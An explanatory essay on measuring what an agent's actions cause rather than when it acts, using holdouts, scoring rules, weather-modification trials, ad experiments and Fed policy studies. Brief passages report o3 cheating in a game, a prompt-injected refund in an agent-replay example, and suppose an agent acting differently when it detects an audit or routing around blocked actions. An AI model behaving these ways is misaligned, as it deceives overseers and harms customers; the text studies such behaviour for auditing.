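An exogenous part weakens the feedback from the model's own predictions, so retraining closes the gap faster. If the forecast had no effect on half of the coins in the earlier example, each round of retraining would remove nine-tenths of the gap instead of four-fifths. But if the exogenous part keeps changing, the target moves too, and the company is always catching up.

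The experiment was a simulation based on credit records for 30,000 people, in which some applicants changed their finances to improve their scores and others ignored the model. When the group that ignored the model changed at random every round, regret was lower if that group's share of the data shrank quickly, but when the group stayed the same, regret was lower if its share remained large.

These results are about prediction error, and a company can keep its error low without knowing what it caused. Suppose half of a bank's customers respond to its model, and defaults rise from 10% to 13% after the bank deploys a new model. The default rate may have risen to 16% among customers who respond and stayed at 10% among the rest, or the reverse. Retraining on the combined data would adjust the model to the 13% rate in either case, but the bank caused the increase only in the first.

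A small trial can also mislead. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar et al., 2026) considers a German employment agency that tests a model in Bavaria before using it nationwide. The model predicts who will stay unemployed, and the agency gives training to those at high risk, which changes their prospects. In the worst case, people in the trial behave as predicted because of the predictions, while the wider population does the opposite. When the researchers applied their theory to German labour records, the guarantee on the model's error weakened as the agency assigned more people to training.

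### A test for influence

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a direct test of whether predictions change outcomes. Before anyone trains a model, the researcher

1. gives each case a prediction of "yes" or "no" by coin flip,
2. waits for the outcomes,
3. compares the two groups with a standard statistical test, such as a chi-squared test, and
4. reports an influence if a difference at least as large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

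In the restaurant example, if a coin flip decided each recommendation, the survival rates of recommended and unrecommended restaurants would be 50% and 50% in city A, 70% and 30% in B, and 90% and 10% in C. The coin flip removes the selection that produced the 80-point difference in city A's log.

If the outcome follows "no" with probability p₀ and "yes" with probability p₁, Gower-Winter and Krempl estimate that each group needs

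N = 3.84 × (p₀ + p₁)(2 − p₀ − p₁) / [2(p₀ − p₁)²]

| Chance after "no" | Chance after "yes" | Cases per group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 12 |
| 50% | 55% | about 770 |
| 50% | 52% | about 4,800 |

These figures are too low for planning a study. The formula gives the number of cases at which a typical sample just reaches the 5% threshold, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes roughly twice as many cases. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects that are too small to detect with the cases available.

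The test assumes that predictions affect everyone in a similar way. If a warning encourages half the students in a group and discourages the other half equally, the averages stay the same and the test detects no effect. A negative result therefore does not rule out influence, though a positive one is still good evidence of it.

Gower-Winter and Krempl found no dataset made for this purpose, so they used records from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion website that had placed some recommended items at random on the left, in the centre or on the right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. In the full data, position affected clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014), but the test found no effect in the women's section (p = 0.87). They then ran the test on 1,000 random samples of each size:

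| Sample size | Detected an effect, men's section | Detected an effect, women's section |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.0% | 4.2% |
| 10,000 | 9.4% | 4.2% |
| 100,000 | 52.3% | 1.6% |

If position has no effect in the women's section, the figures for that section are false-positive rates, and they stay below the intended 5%. The test had little power in the men's section because the effect was tiny and clicks were rare. Both conclusions assume that the result from the full data is correct, but that result came from the same test. An item's position is also not really a prediction, so the study is better evidence about the statistical test than about how people respond to forecasts.

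In some settings the test would be unethical. A hospital could not tell randomly chosen patients that they were going to die, or choose between curative and palliative care by coin flip.

### Can a scoring rule keep a forecaster honest?

Sometimes no forecast can be right. Suppose that a government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a Covid surge exceeds 50%, and that a surge happens if and only if there is no distancing. Any forecast above 50% prevents the surge and any other forecast allows it, so every forecast is wrong.

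*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that a conditional forecast can solve this. The forecaster predicts a surge if there is no distancing and no surge if there is, and this forecast is correct whatever the government does. The method works if the forecast influences the outcome only through the recorded action, and if nothing unrecorded affects both the action and the outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a bank could similarly predict default separately for each interest rate. But it adds that customers may also change their finances to get a better score, and conditioning on the interest rate would not remove that influence.

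Even if a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may score better by giving a false one. A scoring rule assigns a score based on the forecast and the outcome, and it is called proper if an honest forecast gets the highest score on average. The Brier score, −(f − y)², is proper for events that the forecast does not affect, where f is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not.

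Suppose a town asks a forecaster how likely a festival is to make a profit at each of two sites, and will choose the site with the higher forecast. The true chances are 50% by the lake and 25% in the park. An honest forecaster sends the festival to the lake and gets an average score of −0.25. A forecaster who says 20% for the lake and 25% for the park sends it to the park and gets about −0.19, because an event with a 25% chance is easier to predict than one with a 50% chance. The town's chance of a profit has halved, but the park forecast was accurate and nobody checks the lake forecast. Markets where people bet on what would follow each possible decision have the same weakness.

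Boeken and colleagues give these figures in a more abstract form and prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot prevent such problems in general. They also describe two remedies that work under extra conditions.

The town could pay the forecaster a share of the festival's results. The forecaster then wants the town to choose the lake, but could say 90% instead of 50% and earn the same. A bonus for accuracy fixes this, provided it is too small to make the forecaster prefer the worse site. To set the bonus, the town needs to know roughly how much better the best site is than the alternative.

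The town could also stop rewarding forecasters for choosing easy questions. If the true chance is p, the average squared error is

(p − f)² + p(1 − p)

where only the first part is the forecaster's mistake. With repeated festivals, the town can estimate the second part and subtract it. In the coin example, this would give the stable model a penalty of zero and the exaggerating model a penalty of 0.004, so exaggeration would no longer pay. But the forecaster who lied about the lake would also get zero, since the forecast for the park was correct. The lie would earn nothing extra, but it would cost nothing either unless the town sometimes held the festival by the lake anyway.

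*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes another option, which is to have several forecasters compete so that one can gain only at another's expense.

An accurate forecast can still be undesirable, whichever of these methods is used. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that accurate prediction is always possible, however the predictions influence events, but that the resulting predictions are often undesirable. This is compatible with the Covid example because Perdomo judges accuracy over many predictions. A forecaster who alternated between 50% and 51% would see a surge about half the time, so the forecasts would be accurate on average even though each one alone would be wrong. A more serious danger is the subject of a medical paper by van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling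 prophecies*. If doctors stop trying to cure patients whom a model expects to die, more of those patients will die, and the model will look accurate.

### Credit denied and harm excused

An auditor checking whether an agent timed its actions to take credit for an outcome might start by assuming that the agent had no effect on that outcome. If the agent's forecast did influence the outcome, that assumption can be unfair to the agent or to the people it affected.

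Kim and Perdomo describe how a school warning system can lose credit this way. Suppose it identifies 100 students, each with a 60% chance of dropping out. The school helps them, and only 20 drop out. An auditor who assumes that the warnings changed nothing would conclude that the system greatly exaggerated the risk, even though about 40 students stayed because of the help. How much credit the system deserves depends on what the school would have done without it, and it deserves none if teachers would have helped the same students anyway.

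The bank can escape blame for its model's predictions in the same way. Suppose 10 of 100 applicants would default at the ordinary interest rate and 20 at a higher one. The bank predicts 20 defaults, charges the higher rate, and sees 20. Anyone who assumes that the interest rate doesn't affect defaults would conclude that the bank priced the risk correctly, even though the higher rate caused half of the defaults.

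An auditor can also assume without noticing that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, by using the agent's own forecast as the baseline probability. The restaurant guide gives each restaurant it recommends a 90% chance of surviving, and 90% of them survive, so the guide appears to have had no effect. That is correct in city A. In city C, however, the restaurants had only a 10% chance of surviving without the recommendation, and the guide's forecast already included the recommendation's effect.

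## How can an experiment separate contribution from timing?

The auditors in the last section went wrong because they assumed a baseline probability or borrowed one from the agent. An experiment can measure it instead. The usual method is a holdout, a randomly chosen set of cases in which the agent's intended action does not go ahead:

1. The agent commits to an action, and a log records the commitment.
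2. A random draw then allows the action or blocks it.
3. The auditor records the outcome of every committed case, over the same length of time, whether or not the action went ahead.
4. The auditor compares the cases with an allowed action to those with a blocked one.

Suppose the agent in the 1,000-day example commits to acting on all 200 A days, and a coin flip blocks half of its actions. Outcomes follow about 91% of the allowed actions, but they also occur on about 90% of the days with a blocked action. The difference is 1 point, which is the agent's true effect. In the notation of the second section,

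E[Y | committed, allowed] − E[Y | committed, blocked] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | committed]

The selection term disappears because the coin flip is unrelated to the baseline, so the average Y(0) is the same in both groups, apart from chance. The agent may know far more than the auditor about which days are promising, but it used that knowledge when it committed, and the coin flip then spread its commitments across both groups. Even an agent that knew which days would bring the outcome could not get false credit, because the outcome would occur on every day in both groups.

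The days when the agent did not commit are also useful, because they let the auditor measure timing separately:

| | Agent commits to A days | Agent commits to B days |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome rate, action allowed | 91% | 35% |
| Outcome rate, action blocked | 90% | 20% |
| Outcome rate, no commitment | 8.75% | 26.25% |
| Contribution (allowed − blocked) | 1 point | 15 points |
| Timing (blocked − no commitment) | 81.25 points | −6.25 points |

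The contribution in this table is the average effect in the cases the agent chose. It does not measure what the same action would achieve in other cases.

### Why the draw comes after the commitment

If the agent could see the coin flips in advance, it could choose cases that exaggerate its action's effect. Suppose the auditor posts the flips the evening before. The agent could commit to A days when the coin allows the action and to C days when the coin blocks it. The outcome would then follow 91% of the allowed actions and occur on 5% of the blocked days, so the action would appear to add 86 percentage points when it actually adds 1.

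In a medical trial, a doctor who can guess the next assignment may steer healthier patients towards a favoured treatment. In a surgical trial in the UK and Ireland that used sealed envelopes, the patients assigned to the experimental treatment had a median age of 59, compared with 63 for the others. Under reporting guidelines such as the EQUATOR Network's *19. Implementation*, researchers should therefore state whether the people who enrolled patients were separate from those who assigned the treatments. With a software agent, the auditor can wait until each commitment is logged, then generate the draw on a machine the agent cannot read.

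The auditor must also keep every committed case in the comparison. If the agent could cancel its less promising commitments after an "allow", the allowed group would again have a higher baseline.

### How many cases does it take?

If p₁ is the outcome rate with the action and p₀ the rate without it, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

cases. The factor 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the effect, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no effect. The 15-point effect on B days needs about 135 cases per group. The 1-point effect on A days needs about 13,500, and an agent that commits to 200 days in every 1,000 would take about 370 years to supply them.

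A much smaller audit can still show that an agent owes nearly all its credit to timing, even if it cannot measure the agent's small contribution. With 100 A days in each group, a typical 95% interval for the effect would run from −7 to 9 points, so the auditor could not tell the agent from one that does nothing. But the agent would need an effect of at least 46 points to have caused most of the 91 outcomes that followed its allowed actions, and that is far above the interval. The audit would also measure the timing figure of 81 points to within about 6 points.

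### Cloud seeding on trial

Rainmakers eventually faced experiments of this kind. In 1946, researchers showed that dry ice and silver iodide could turn the supercooled water in clouds to ice, and in the 1950s companies sold cloud seeding widely. Braham (1979), in *Field Experimentation in Weather Modification*, recalls that many people distrusted the results commercial operators quoted. Some critics accused the operators of manipulating their data. The operators said they could not randomize because their customers objected to giving up perhaps half of their seeding opportunities.

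Braham's group at the University of Chicago designed Project Whitetop to avoid these criticisms. It ran in southern Missouri in the summers of 1960 to 1964. The team used a forecast at the start of each day to pick days likely to have suitable clouds. They then decided where the planes would fly, and after that a random draw determined whether the planes would seed. The researchers sometimes departed from their own rules for picking days, but Braham points out that they made every such decision before the draw. Of the 198 days they picked, the draw assigned 102 to seeding and 96 to no seeding. Wayne Decker, at another university, processed the rain-gauge readings without knowing which days had been assigned to seeding.

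Less rain fell on the seeded days than on the others, although the statistical evidence for a decrease was very weak. Rainfall was also lower in places the silver iodide did not reach, and critics found that on one class of days the shortage began in the early morning, hours before the seeding. The random draw may have given the seeded group drier days. With only 198 days and very variable rain, the selection term can be large in a single experiment even when days are assigned at random.

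Researchers later divided the Whitetop days by cloud height and found large increases in rain on some days and large decreases on others. Splits made after seeing the results can suggest new experiments, but they are weak evidence because, with enough subgroups, some will differ by chance.

The National Hail Research Experiment tested whether seeding could reduce hail in northeastern Colorado in the summers of 1972 to 1974. *Putting weather modification to the test* (2010), published by UCAR, which manages the research centre behind the experiment, explains that the team opened a sealed envelope to learn whether to seed, then gave the following day the opposite treatment. Alternating made planning easier, but it let the team know half of the assignments in advance. An agent free to choose its cases could have exploited this knowledge. The hail researchers had less room to do so because a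 radar criterion determined which days qualified, as *Results of a Randomized Hail Suppression Experiment in Northeast Colorado. Part IX* (Foote, Knight and Summers, 1979) describes.

The seeded half of the 57 storms produced slightly more hail, a difference that could easily be chance. The team also had fewer cases than it needed. According to UCAR (1999), there were 22 hail days in 1972 and only six in 1973. The organizers stopped seeding after three of the five planned summers because they thought two more were unlikely to show a reduction. Part 2 of *Results of a Randomized Hail Suppression Experiment in Northeast Colorado*, the main statistical analysis, detected no effect, but its confidence intervals were so wide that seeding could have had a real effect that the experiment missed.

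Later trials of a different method, seeding clouds with salt and other particles that attract water, looked more promising. Silverman (2003), in *A Critical Assessment of Hygroscopic Seeding of Convective Clouds for Rainfall Enhancement*, reviewed four randomized experiments:

| Trial | Cases | Measured increase in rain | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 127 storms | 59% in the first hour | 0.026 |
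| Mexico | 99 storms | 58% in the first hour | 0.058 |
| Thailand | 67 groups of clouds | 109% over their lifetime | 0.02 |
| India | 160 days | 24% in 24 hours | 0.04 |

These figures are less convincing than they look. In South Africa, the storms in the seeded group were already producing 36% more rain in the ten minutes before the draw, and adjusting for this reduced the increase from 59% to 41%. The Mexican researchers had planned so many tests that a few were likely to succeed by chance. In India, rain increased by 65% in one target area and fell by 8% in the other. Silverman accepted that the South African and Thai trials had produced statistically significant increases, but judged the method unproven because the theory behind it could not explain them.

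Cloud seeding continues in nine US states, according to *Cloud Seeding Technology* (2024), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). Gizmodo's *Feds Say the Technology They Use to Control the Weather Doesn't Work* quotes the review's finding that one study measured an average increase of 3% across 118 randomized cases, which was not statistically significant. That result is compatible with a small benefit, so Gizmodo's headline overstates the evidence. Operators' own records are unlikely to settle the matter, because GAO estimates that over half of the reports they file with the US government contain errors, according to E&E News' *NOAA must ramp up oversight of weather modification, GAO says*.

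### Random delays

A client who won't let an experiment cancel any of an agent's actions might let it delay some. Suppose that each time an agent decides to restart a failed website, a random draw determines whether it restarts the site at once or waits ten minutes. If its restarts work, the sites it restarts at once should recover sooner. If it only restarts sites that are about to recover anyway, the delayed sites will recover just as quickly, often before the restart.

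The delayed cases are a holdout only until the delay ends, so this design measures the benefit of acting ten minutes earlier rather than the benefit of acting at all. It would miss the value of a repair that works equally well at any time that day, unless the auditor compared the sites during those ten minutes.

The analysis should group cases by the randomly assigned delay, even if the actual delay was different. *Testing the limits of past-adapted explanations by post-endpoint randomisation* (2026) adopts this rule for an experiment on brain activity before a delayed signal, where screens and audio equipment can add small timing errors. Grouping by actual delay is riskier with a website. If the agent waited 15 minutes instead of the assigned ten whenever an outage looked serious, this grouping would make waiting look harmful.

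### Drawing again at every decision

A micro-randomized trial repeats the random draw each time an agent could act, often hundreds of times for the same person. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages inactive people to move. Five times a day for 42 days, the app either sent a suggestion, with probability 0.6, or sent nothing. A wristband counted the person's steps over the next 30 minutes.

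The five times included lunch and the journeys to and from work, when step counts vary most. If the app had been credited with every step after a suggestion, it would have received credit for many ordinary walks to the station. The random draws remove these walks from the comparison, because people also walk to the station when the app sends nothing. With up to 210 draws per person, the researchers could also test whether the suggestions worked better in some places or lost their effect over time.

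Such a trial measures what researchers call an excursion effect. *Doubly Robust Estimation with Stabilized Weights for Binary Proximal Outcomes* (2025) defines it as the expected difference in the short-term outcome between delivering the treatment and withholding it, given the person's recent history and availability. HeartSteps, for example, did not send suggestions to people who seemed to be driving, so it could not estimate an effect for drivers. The effect also depends on the rest of the schedule, since one more suggestion may do less for someone who already gets three a day than for someone who gets none.

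A change of timing can also look like a contribution if the experiment measures outcomes over only a short window. Qian and colleagues note that a person who walks after a suggestion may walk less later. Similarly, an ad that moves a purchase from Friday to Wednesday would look effective if the advertiser stopped counting on Thursday.

*Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing et al., 2026) applied this design to AI agents to study when it is worth having a stronger model review an agent's work. In one test, an agent handled simulated customers of an online shop. Each time it proposed a tool call, such as cancelling an order, the system recorded the proposal and flipped a coin to decide whether to run the call immediately or send it to a reviewer. The reviewer could approve the call, replace it or ask the customer for more information. A reviewer that looked only at calls that were already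 correct would have an excellent record, but comparing the reviewed calls with those that ran immediately would show that it added nothing.

The value of review varied between types of call. In a second test, on a simulated phone, reviewing all calls for time and calculations raised the agent's score by 1.8 points (95% interval −0.2 to 3.8). For the calls that built a timestamp, the gain was 6.9 points (interval 1.2 to 12.6). Because the researchers examined 49 groups of calls, a few were likely to stand out by chance, and they recommend confirming such results in separate trials.

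Researchers can also use the same data to predict the effect of a fixed rule, such as reviewing every request for order details, although this requires extra assumptions about how effects vary. Sawarni and colleagues checked nine such predictions for the shopping agent by running each rule 456 times. The predictions and the direct runs both showed a gain for all nine rules, and their confidence intervals overlapped for each rule. The agents were small models, so the sizes of the gains may not carry over to stronger ones. An auditor could still use the same arrangement to block an agent's own actions and measure what they add.

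### Ghost ads

An advertiser can easily keep an ad from a random half of all users, but it is harder to tell which of those users the system would have shown it to. If only 3% of users would see the ad, comparing everyone in the two halves mostly compares people the ad could not affect. Restricting the comparison to that 3% would give equally precise results with an experiment about a thirty-third of the size, if purchases vary about as much among them as among all users.

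Advertisers used to identify the people in the control group who would have seen their ad by showing that group a charity's ad instead. This worked until platforms began to learn which users click on which ads. *Ghost Ads* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2016) describes a hypothetical experiment in which half the users are eligible for an ad for luxury shoes and the other half for an ad about rescuing sea turtles. The platform shows the shoe ad to people who like fashion and the turtle ad to people who like nature. Comparing the two groups' shoe purchases brings back the selection term, because people who like fashion would probably buy more luxury shoes even without the ad.

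With ghost ads, the platform instead simulates an auction for each control-group user, with the shoe ad included. If the shoe ad wins, the platform records a "ghost" impression and shows the ad that would have appeared without the shoe company. The log then contains the system's commitments in both groups. The control group may see a competitor's ad, which is the right comparison for a company deciding whether to advertise.

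Websites sometimes reject an ad that has won the auction, and the platform can't observe this in the control group. Johnson and colleagues therefore developed a version that runs the simulated auction for both groups and compares everyone for whom the shoe ad was expected to appear. They tested it on a sports retailer's ads to people who had already looked at its products. Many of these people would have bought anyway, but the ads still raised sales by 10.8%. *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2017) reports 432 later experiments on Google's ad network, with median increases of 17% in website visits and 8% in purchases and other conversions.

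### Replaying a software agent

A developer can often rerun a software agent, though no one can rerun January 1916 without Hatfield. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes an open-source tool that reruns agents to find which step caused a failure. In the main example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation.

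The tool records everything the model saw before each step. To test a step, it keeps the earlier steps fixed, has the model choose that step again, and lets the agent continue from there. It does this many times and compares how often the run ends badly. Since a new choice early in the run also leads to new choices later, even an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which choosing again still makes a statistically clear difference, after which the failure is no longer avoidable.

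Shah tested the method on artificial models with known causes. In a model with three steps, the tool correctly identified the middle one as decisive. In another, the run failed only if two particular steps both went wrong. Using Shapley's rule for sharing credit, the tool gave those steps 0.44 and 0.45 and the third step almost nothing. These shares added up to 0.909, and the exact total was 0.91. This is good evidence that the calculations are right, but it doesn't show how well the tool diagnoses real agents.

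Gerson and Aditya, two researchers in an AI safety training programme, applied a similar method to commercial models. They had OpenAI's o3 play a game it could win only by cheating or by paying for a hint, then restarted recorded games 20 times from just before an action and 20 times from just after it. o3 became more likely to cheat after it had tried and failed to read its opponent's code. With so few restarts, the difference between the two cheating rates can have a standard error of 16 percentage points, so the method could detect only large effects. They also replayed only four games.

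An auditor needs to compare the action with doing nothing, not with another choice by the same agent, as with the training methods in the third section. Shah's tool can also force a particular action, so an auditor could make an agent wait instead of restarting a website. If the simulator keeps the causes of the outage the same, the auditor needs only one replay to observe both Y(1) and Y(0), which is impossible outside a simulation. If it generates a new outage each time, the auditor needs many replays.

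The simulator is also the method's main weakness. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools, because rerunning a real refund would send real money. A simulated website recovers only when its designer programmed it to, so the baseline is only as accurate as the designer's assumptions. Replay can show what an agent contributes in a test environment, but measuring its contribution in real use still requires a holdout.

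### Objections to holdouts

If an action works, withholding it loses outcomes. In the B-day experiment with 135 cases per group, the client loses about 20. Blocking only 10% of actions halves this loss, but the experiment then needs about 650 cases instead of 270. On A days, blocking 100 actions loses the client one outcome and saves the price of the actions. The cloud seeders' customers who refused to give up half their opportunities assumed the benefit that the experiment was meant to measure. Where withholding could cause serious harm, as with an effective medical treatment, a short delay or a comparison with the best alternative may be the only acceptable design.

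An action can also affect the holdout, where it was blocked. Suppose a training programme helps 60 of its 100 trainees find jobs, while only 40 of the 100 people in the holdout find one. If the trainees took ten jobs that people in the holdout would otherwise have got, the programme created no jobs, despite the difference of 20 points. The usual solution is to randomize whole towns or regions, as eBay did with its search ads. The Indian seeding trial used two areas of 1,600 square kilometres with a buffer between them. Randomizing whole areas leaves fewer units to compare, so the results are less precise.

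Holdouts can also mislead when a client uses them to compare two agents. Braun and Schwartz (2021), in *The A/B Test Deception*, examine tests in which a platform randomly makes each user eligible for ad A or ad B, then decides which eligible users will actually see it. Suppose ad A raises the chance of a purchase by 6 points among keen shoppers and 2 points among casual ones, while ad B raises it by 5 and 1. Ad A is better for everyone. But if the platform shows ad A mostly to casual shoppers and ad B mostly to keen ones, the results can reverse:

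| | Share of viewers who are keen | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ad A | 20% | 2.8 points |
| Ad B | 80% | 4.2 points |

Each figure correctly estimates what that ad contributed among the people who saw it, and Braun and Schwartz accept that holdouts and ghost ads are valid for comparing one ad with no ad. But the figures do not show that ad B is more persuasive. To compare the two ads, the platform would have to show both to the same mix of people, as Braun and Schwartz do in a simulation. Similarly, a client comparing two agents could wait until both had committed to a case and then choose between them at random.

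Finally, an agent might behave differently during a test, as critics allege Honey's software did with likely auditors. If it recognized the test, it could commit to B days until the test ended and then return to A days. The auditor would correctly measure an effect of 15 points, but the client would then pay for an effect of 1 point. An agent that learns which actions the draw blocked could also try another route, such as phoning a customer it was not allowed to email. The auditor should close those routes where possible and otherwise count the case as blocked.

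If the client always blocked a random 5% of an agent's actions, the agent would have no untested period to exploit. This permanent holdout would lose the client only 1.5 outcomes in every 1,000 days from an agent that acts on B days. Detecting the 15-point effect would take about 1,200 commitments. An agent that acts on one day in five would need more than 16 years to make that many, but a large advertising system makes that many decisions in moments.

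## What can an audit show without an experiment?

A holdout requires someone who can block an agent's actions, but an auditor who arrives afterward has only the records. One substitute is a forecast, recorded before each decision by someone other than the agent, of the chance that the outcome will happen if the agent does nothing. If the agent acts, its credit is 1 if the outcome happens or 0 if it doesn't, minus the forecast. A rainmaker who starts work when the chance of rain is 90% would score 0.1 if rain fell and -0.9 if it didn't, so picking a cloudy day would bring no advantage.

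### When a forecast removes false credit

Let I stand for everything the agent knows when it decides, and let A be 1 if it acts and 0 if it holds back. With f as the recorded forecast,

credit = A × (Y − f)

Suppose the forecast is calibrated and uses everything the agent knows, so that f = E[Y(0) | I]. If the agent has no effect, the outcome Y is always Y(0). Once I is fixed, so is the agent's choice, and

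E[credit | I] = A × (E[Y(0) | I] − f) = 0

If the agent has no effect, its average credit is zero in every situation it can recognize, so it is zero overall, whenever the agent chooses to act. This also holds if the agent sometimes decides by coin flip, as long as the coin is unrelated to the outcome. If the agent has an effect, the same steps show that its average credit equals what it caused. In the 1,000-day example, with forecasts of 90%, 20% and 5% for the three types of day, the agent earns an average of 2 by acting on the A days and 30 by acting on the B days.

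Calibration alone is not enough. Suppose the outcome has a 90% chance on half of all days and a 10% chance on the rest, and the auditor forecasts 50% every day. The forecast is calibrated, because the outcome does happen on half the days. But an agent that can tell the days apart will act only on the 90% days and earn 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 per action without changing anything. In general,

false credit per action = average of (E[Y(0) | I] − f) over the days when the agent acts

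so the agent profits from whatever it knows and the forecast leaves out. In the 1,000-day example, a forecast of 25% every day would give 0.66 per action on A days, where the effect is 0.01, and 0.10 on B days, where it is 0.15.

The forecast must also describe what would happen without the action. If the forecaster expects the agent to act on a B day and so forecasts 35%, the agent earns nothing on average, even when its work is useful.

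An auditor can partly check whether the agent knows more than the forecast by looking at the days when the agent didn't act. On those days Y is Y(0), so the outcomes should match the forecasts on average. In the 50% example, the outcome happens on only 10% of those days, which is a strong sign that the agent knew which days to avoid. But the forecaster could also be bad at predicting those days. The check is impossible if the agent acts every day.

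If the auditor knows that the forecasts are right on average over all days, they can use the shortfall on days without action to correct the estimate of what the agent caused. In the A-day example, a forecast of 25% implies 200 outcomes on the 800 days without action, but only 70 occurred. The missing 130 must belong to the 200 days with action, so those days would have had 50 + 130 = 180 outcomes without the action. They had 182, so the agent caused 2. However, chance alone would typically move the total for the 1,000 days by about 9 outcomes in either direction, so from one such period the auditor could detect the 30 outcomes caused on B days but not the 2 caused on A days. The average also has to come from a time before the agent started work, and conditions may have changed since then, as they did for the farmers of Medicine Hat.

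### What the Federal Reserve knew

Economists face this problem when they try to measure the effect of interest rates. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tends to cut rates when it expects a recession, so output may fall after a cut even if the cut helped. Here the selection term hides the agent's contribution, as it did for the doctor who ventilated the sickest patients.

*A New Measure of Monetary Shocks* (Romer and Romer, 2004) draws on an unusually good record of what the agent, in this case the Fed, knew. Before each meeting of the Fed's rate-setting committee, Fed staff prepared forecasts in a document called the Greenbook. Romer and Romer used minutes and internal memos to work out how much the committee intended to change its main interest rate at each meeting from 1969 to 1996. They used a regression to predict those changes from the rate before the meeting and the staff's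 forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment. The regression explained 28% of the variation. They treated the unexplained part of each change as the action whose effect they would measure.

By this measure, an unexplained rise of one percentage point lowered industrial production by 4.3% at the low point, about two years later. Prices barely moved for 22 months and were 6% lower after four years. When Romer and Romer used the actual interest rate instead, the effect on production was smaller and slower, and prices appeared to rise throughout the four years after a rate increase. A likely reason is that the Fed raises rates when it expects inflation.

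The method doesn't require the Fed to act at random. Some changes came from worries about the exchange rate, from politics, or from a new chairman's dislike of inflation. John Cochrane points out in *Comments on "A new measure of monetary shocks"* (2004) that a response to the weather forecast would work just as well for measuring the effect on output, as long as the weather was unrelated to expected output. But if the economic forecast determined every action, the regression would leave nothing to study. An agent that acts on every A day and on no other day has this problem, because its log contains no A days without an action.

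Cochrane also notes that the method requires the Greenbook forecast to equal the best prediction from everything the Fed knows, which is the condition in the proof above. Romer and Romer give some evidence for it. The staff usually finished the forecasts only six days before the meeting and normally assumed no immediate change in policy, so they were predicting something close to Y(0). At 35 meetings that allowed a comparison, the committee members' own growth forecasts differed from the staff's by an average of 0.28 percentage points. Romer and Romer acknowledge that any useful information beyond the Greenbook figures would bias their results, but they think the bias is small.

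Twenty years later, in *Identifying Monetary Policy Shocks*, Aruoba and Drechsel (2024) found that the staff's figures did leave out information contained in the text of their documents. They measured how positively or negatively the documents discussed each of 296 economic terms, and found that this wording predicted errors in the staff's forecasts. For unemployment, the wording around a single term was enough to predict the errors. One reason is that the figures gave the most likely outcome, while the text described the risk of something much worse or better. For the period since 1982, forecasts of output, inflation and unemployment explained about half of the variation in interest rate changes, while a model that added more forecasts and the wording explained 94%.

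Romer and Romer's measure therefore probably still contains some of the Fed's foresight, though this doesn't invalidate their whole approach. The larger model has more variables than there were meetings, so it might also remove some changes that would have helped measure the effect. As Romer and Romer note, losing useful changes makes an estimate less precise without biasing it, so removing too much is usually safer than removing too little.

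An auditor of a software agent could copy Aruoba and Drechsel's check by testing whether anything in the agent's logs predicts the baseline forecast's errors on days when the agent did not act. If something does, the forecast is incomplete. Even if nothing does, the agent may have used information that is missing from the logs or that the test was too crude to detect.

### Which knowledge deserves credit?

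A baseline that includes everything the agent knows suits a rainmaker but not a fund manager, because investors are partly paying for foresight.

Ferson and Schadt (1996), in *Measuring Fund Strategy and Performance in Changing Economic Conditions*, therefore subtract only what public information could have predicted. The usual calculation of alpha assumes that a fund's exposure to the market stays the same. Their version lets it change with public information z, such as the level of interest rates at the start of the month:

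fund's return − cash return = α + (b₀ + b₁z) × (market return − cash return) + noise

Suppose a public signal shows each quarter whether shares are expected to beat cash by 4% or only match it, and both are equally common. A manager puts all of the fund in shares in good quarters and 20% in bad ones, so the fund beats cash by an average of 2% a quarter. A fixed mix with the same average exposure, 60%, would beat cash by only 1.2%. The manager therefore seems to add 0.8 points a quarter over the fixed mix, but adds nothing over a rule that anyone could have followed by reading the signal.

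Ferson and Schadt found that accounting for public information changed measured fund performance by a statistically and economically significant amount. The average fund in their sample looked better after the adjustment, which can happen if funds tend to hold fewer shares when public signals are good. Any remaining alpha could come from private information, luck, or a public signal that the model omits. An investor who would not have followed a public signal still gained from the manager's use of it.

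### The dispute over decision markets

An auditor could get the forecast from a market instead of writing it. In a decision market, people bet on what will follow each option, and the organizer refunds all bets on the options not chosen. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed governing by such markets, a system he calls futarchy. If contracts that pay $1 when a project succeeds trade at 70 cents for one manager and 50 cents for another, the first manager would not necessarily raise the chance of success by 20 points.

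The blogger Dynomight objects that these prices are conditional probabilities and not causal effects. Anders_H (2015), in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, had made the same objection with an example in which the decision has no effect at all. Seven states of the world are equally likely, and an election has no influence on whether a foreign leader launches a nuclear attack. The attack happens in two of the seven states whoever wins. But candidate H wins in three of the states, one of which has an attack, and candidate J wins in four, one of which has an attack. So

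P(attack | H wins) = 1/3 and P(attack | J wins) = 1/4

while P(attack | do(elect H)) = P(attack | do(elect J)) = 2/7

The market would make H look about 8 percentage points more dangerous, entirely because of selection. The foreign leader may lose power before the attack, and whether that happens is related to who wins.

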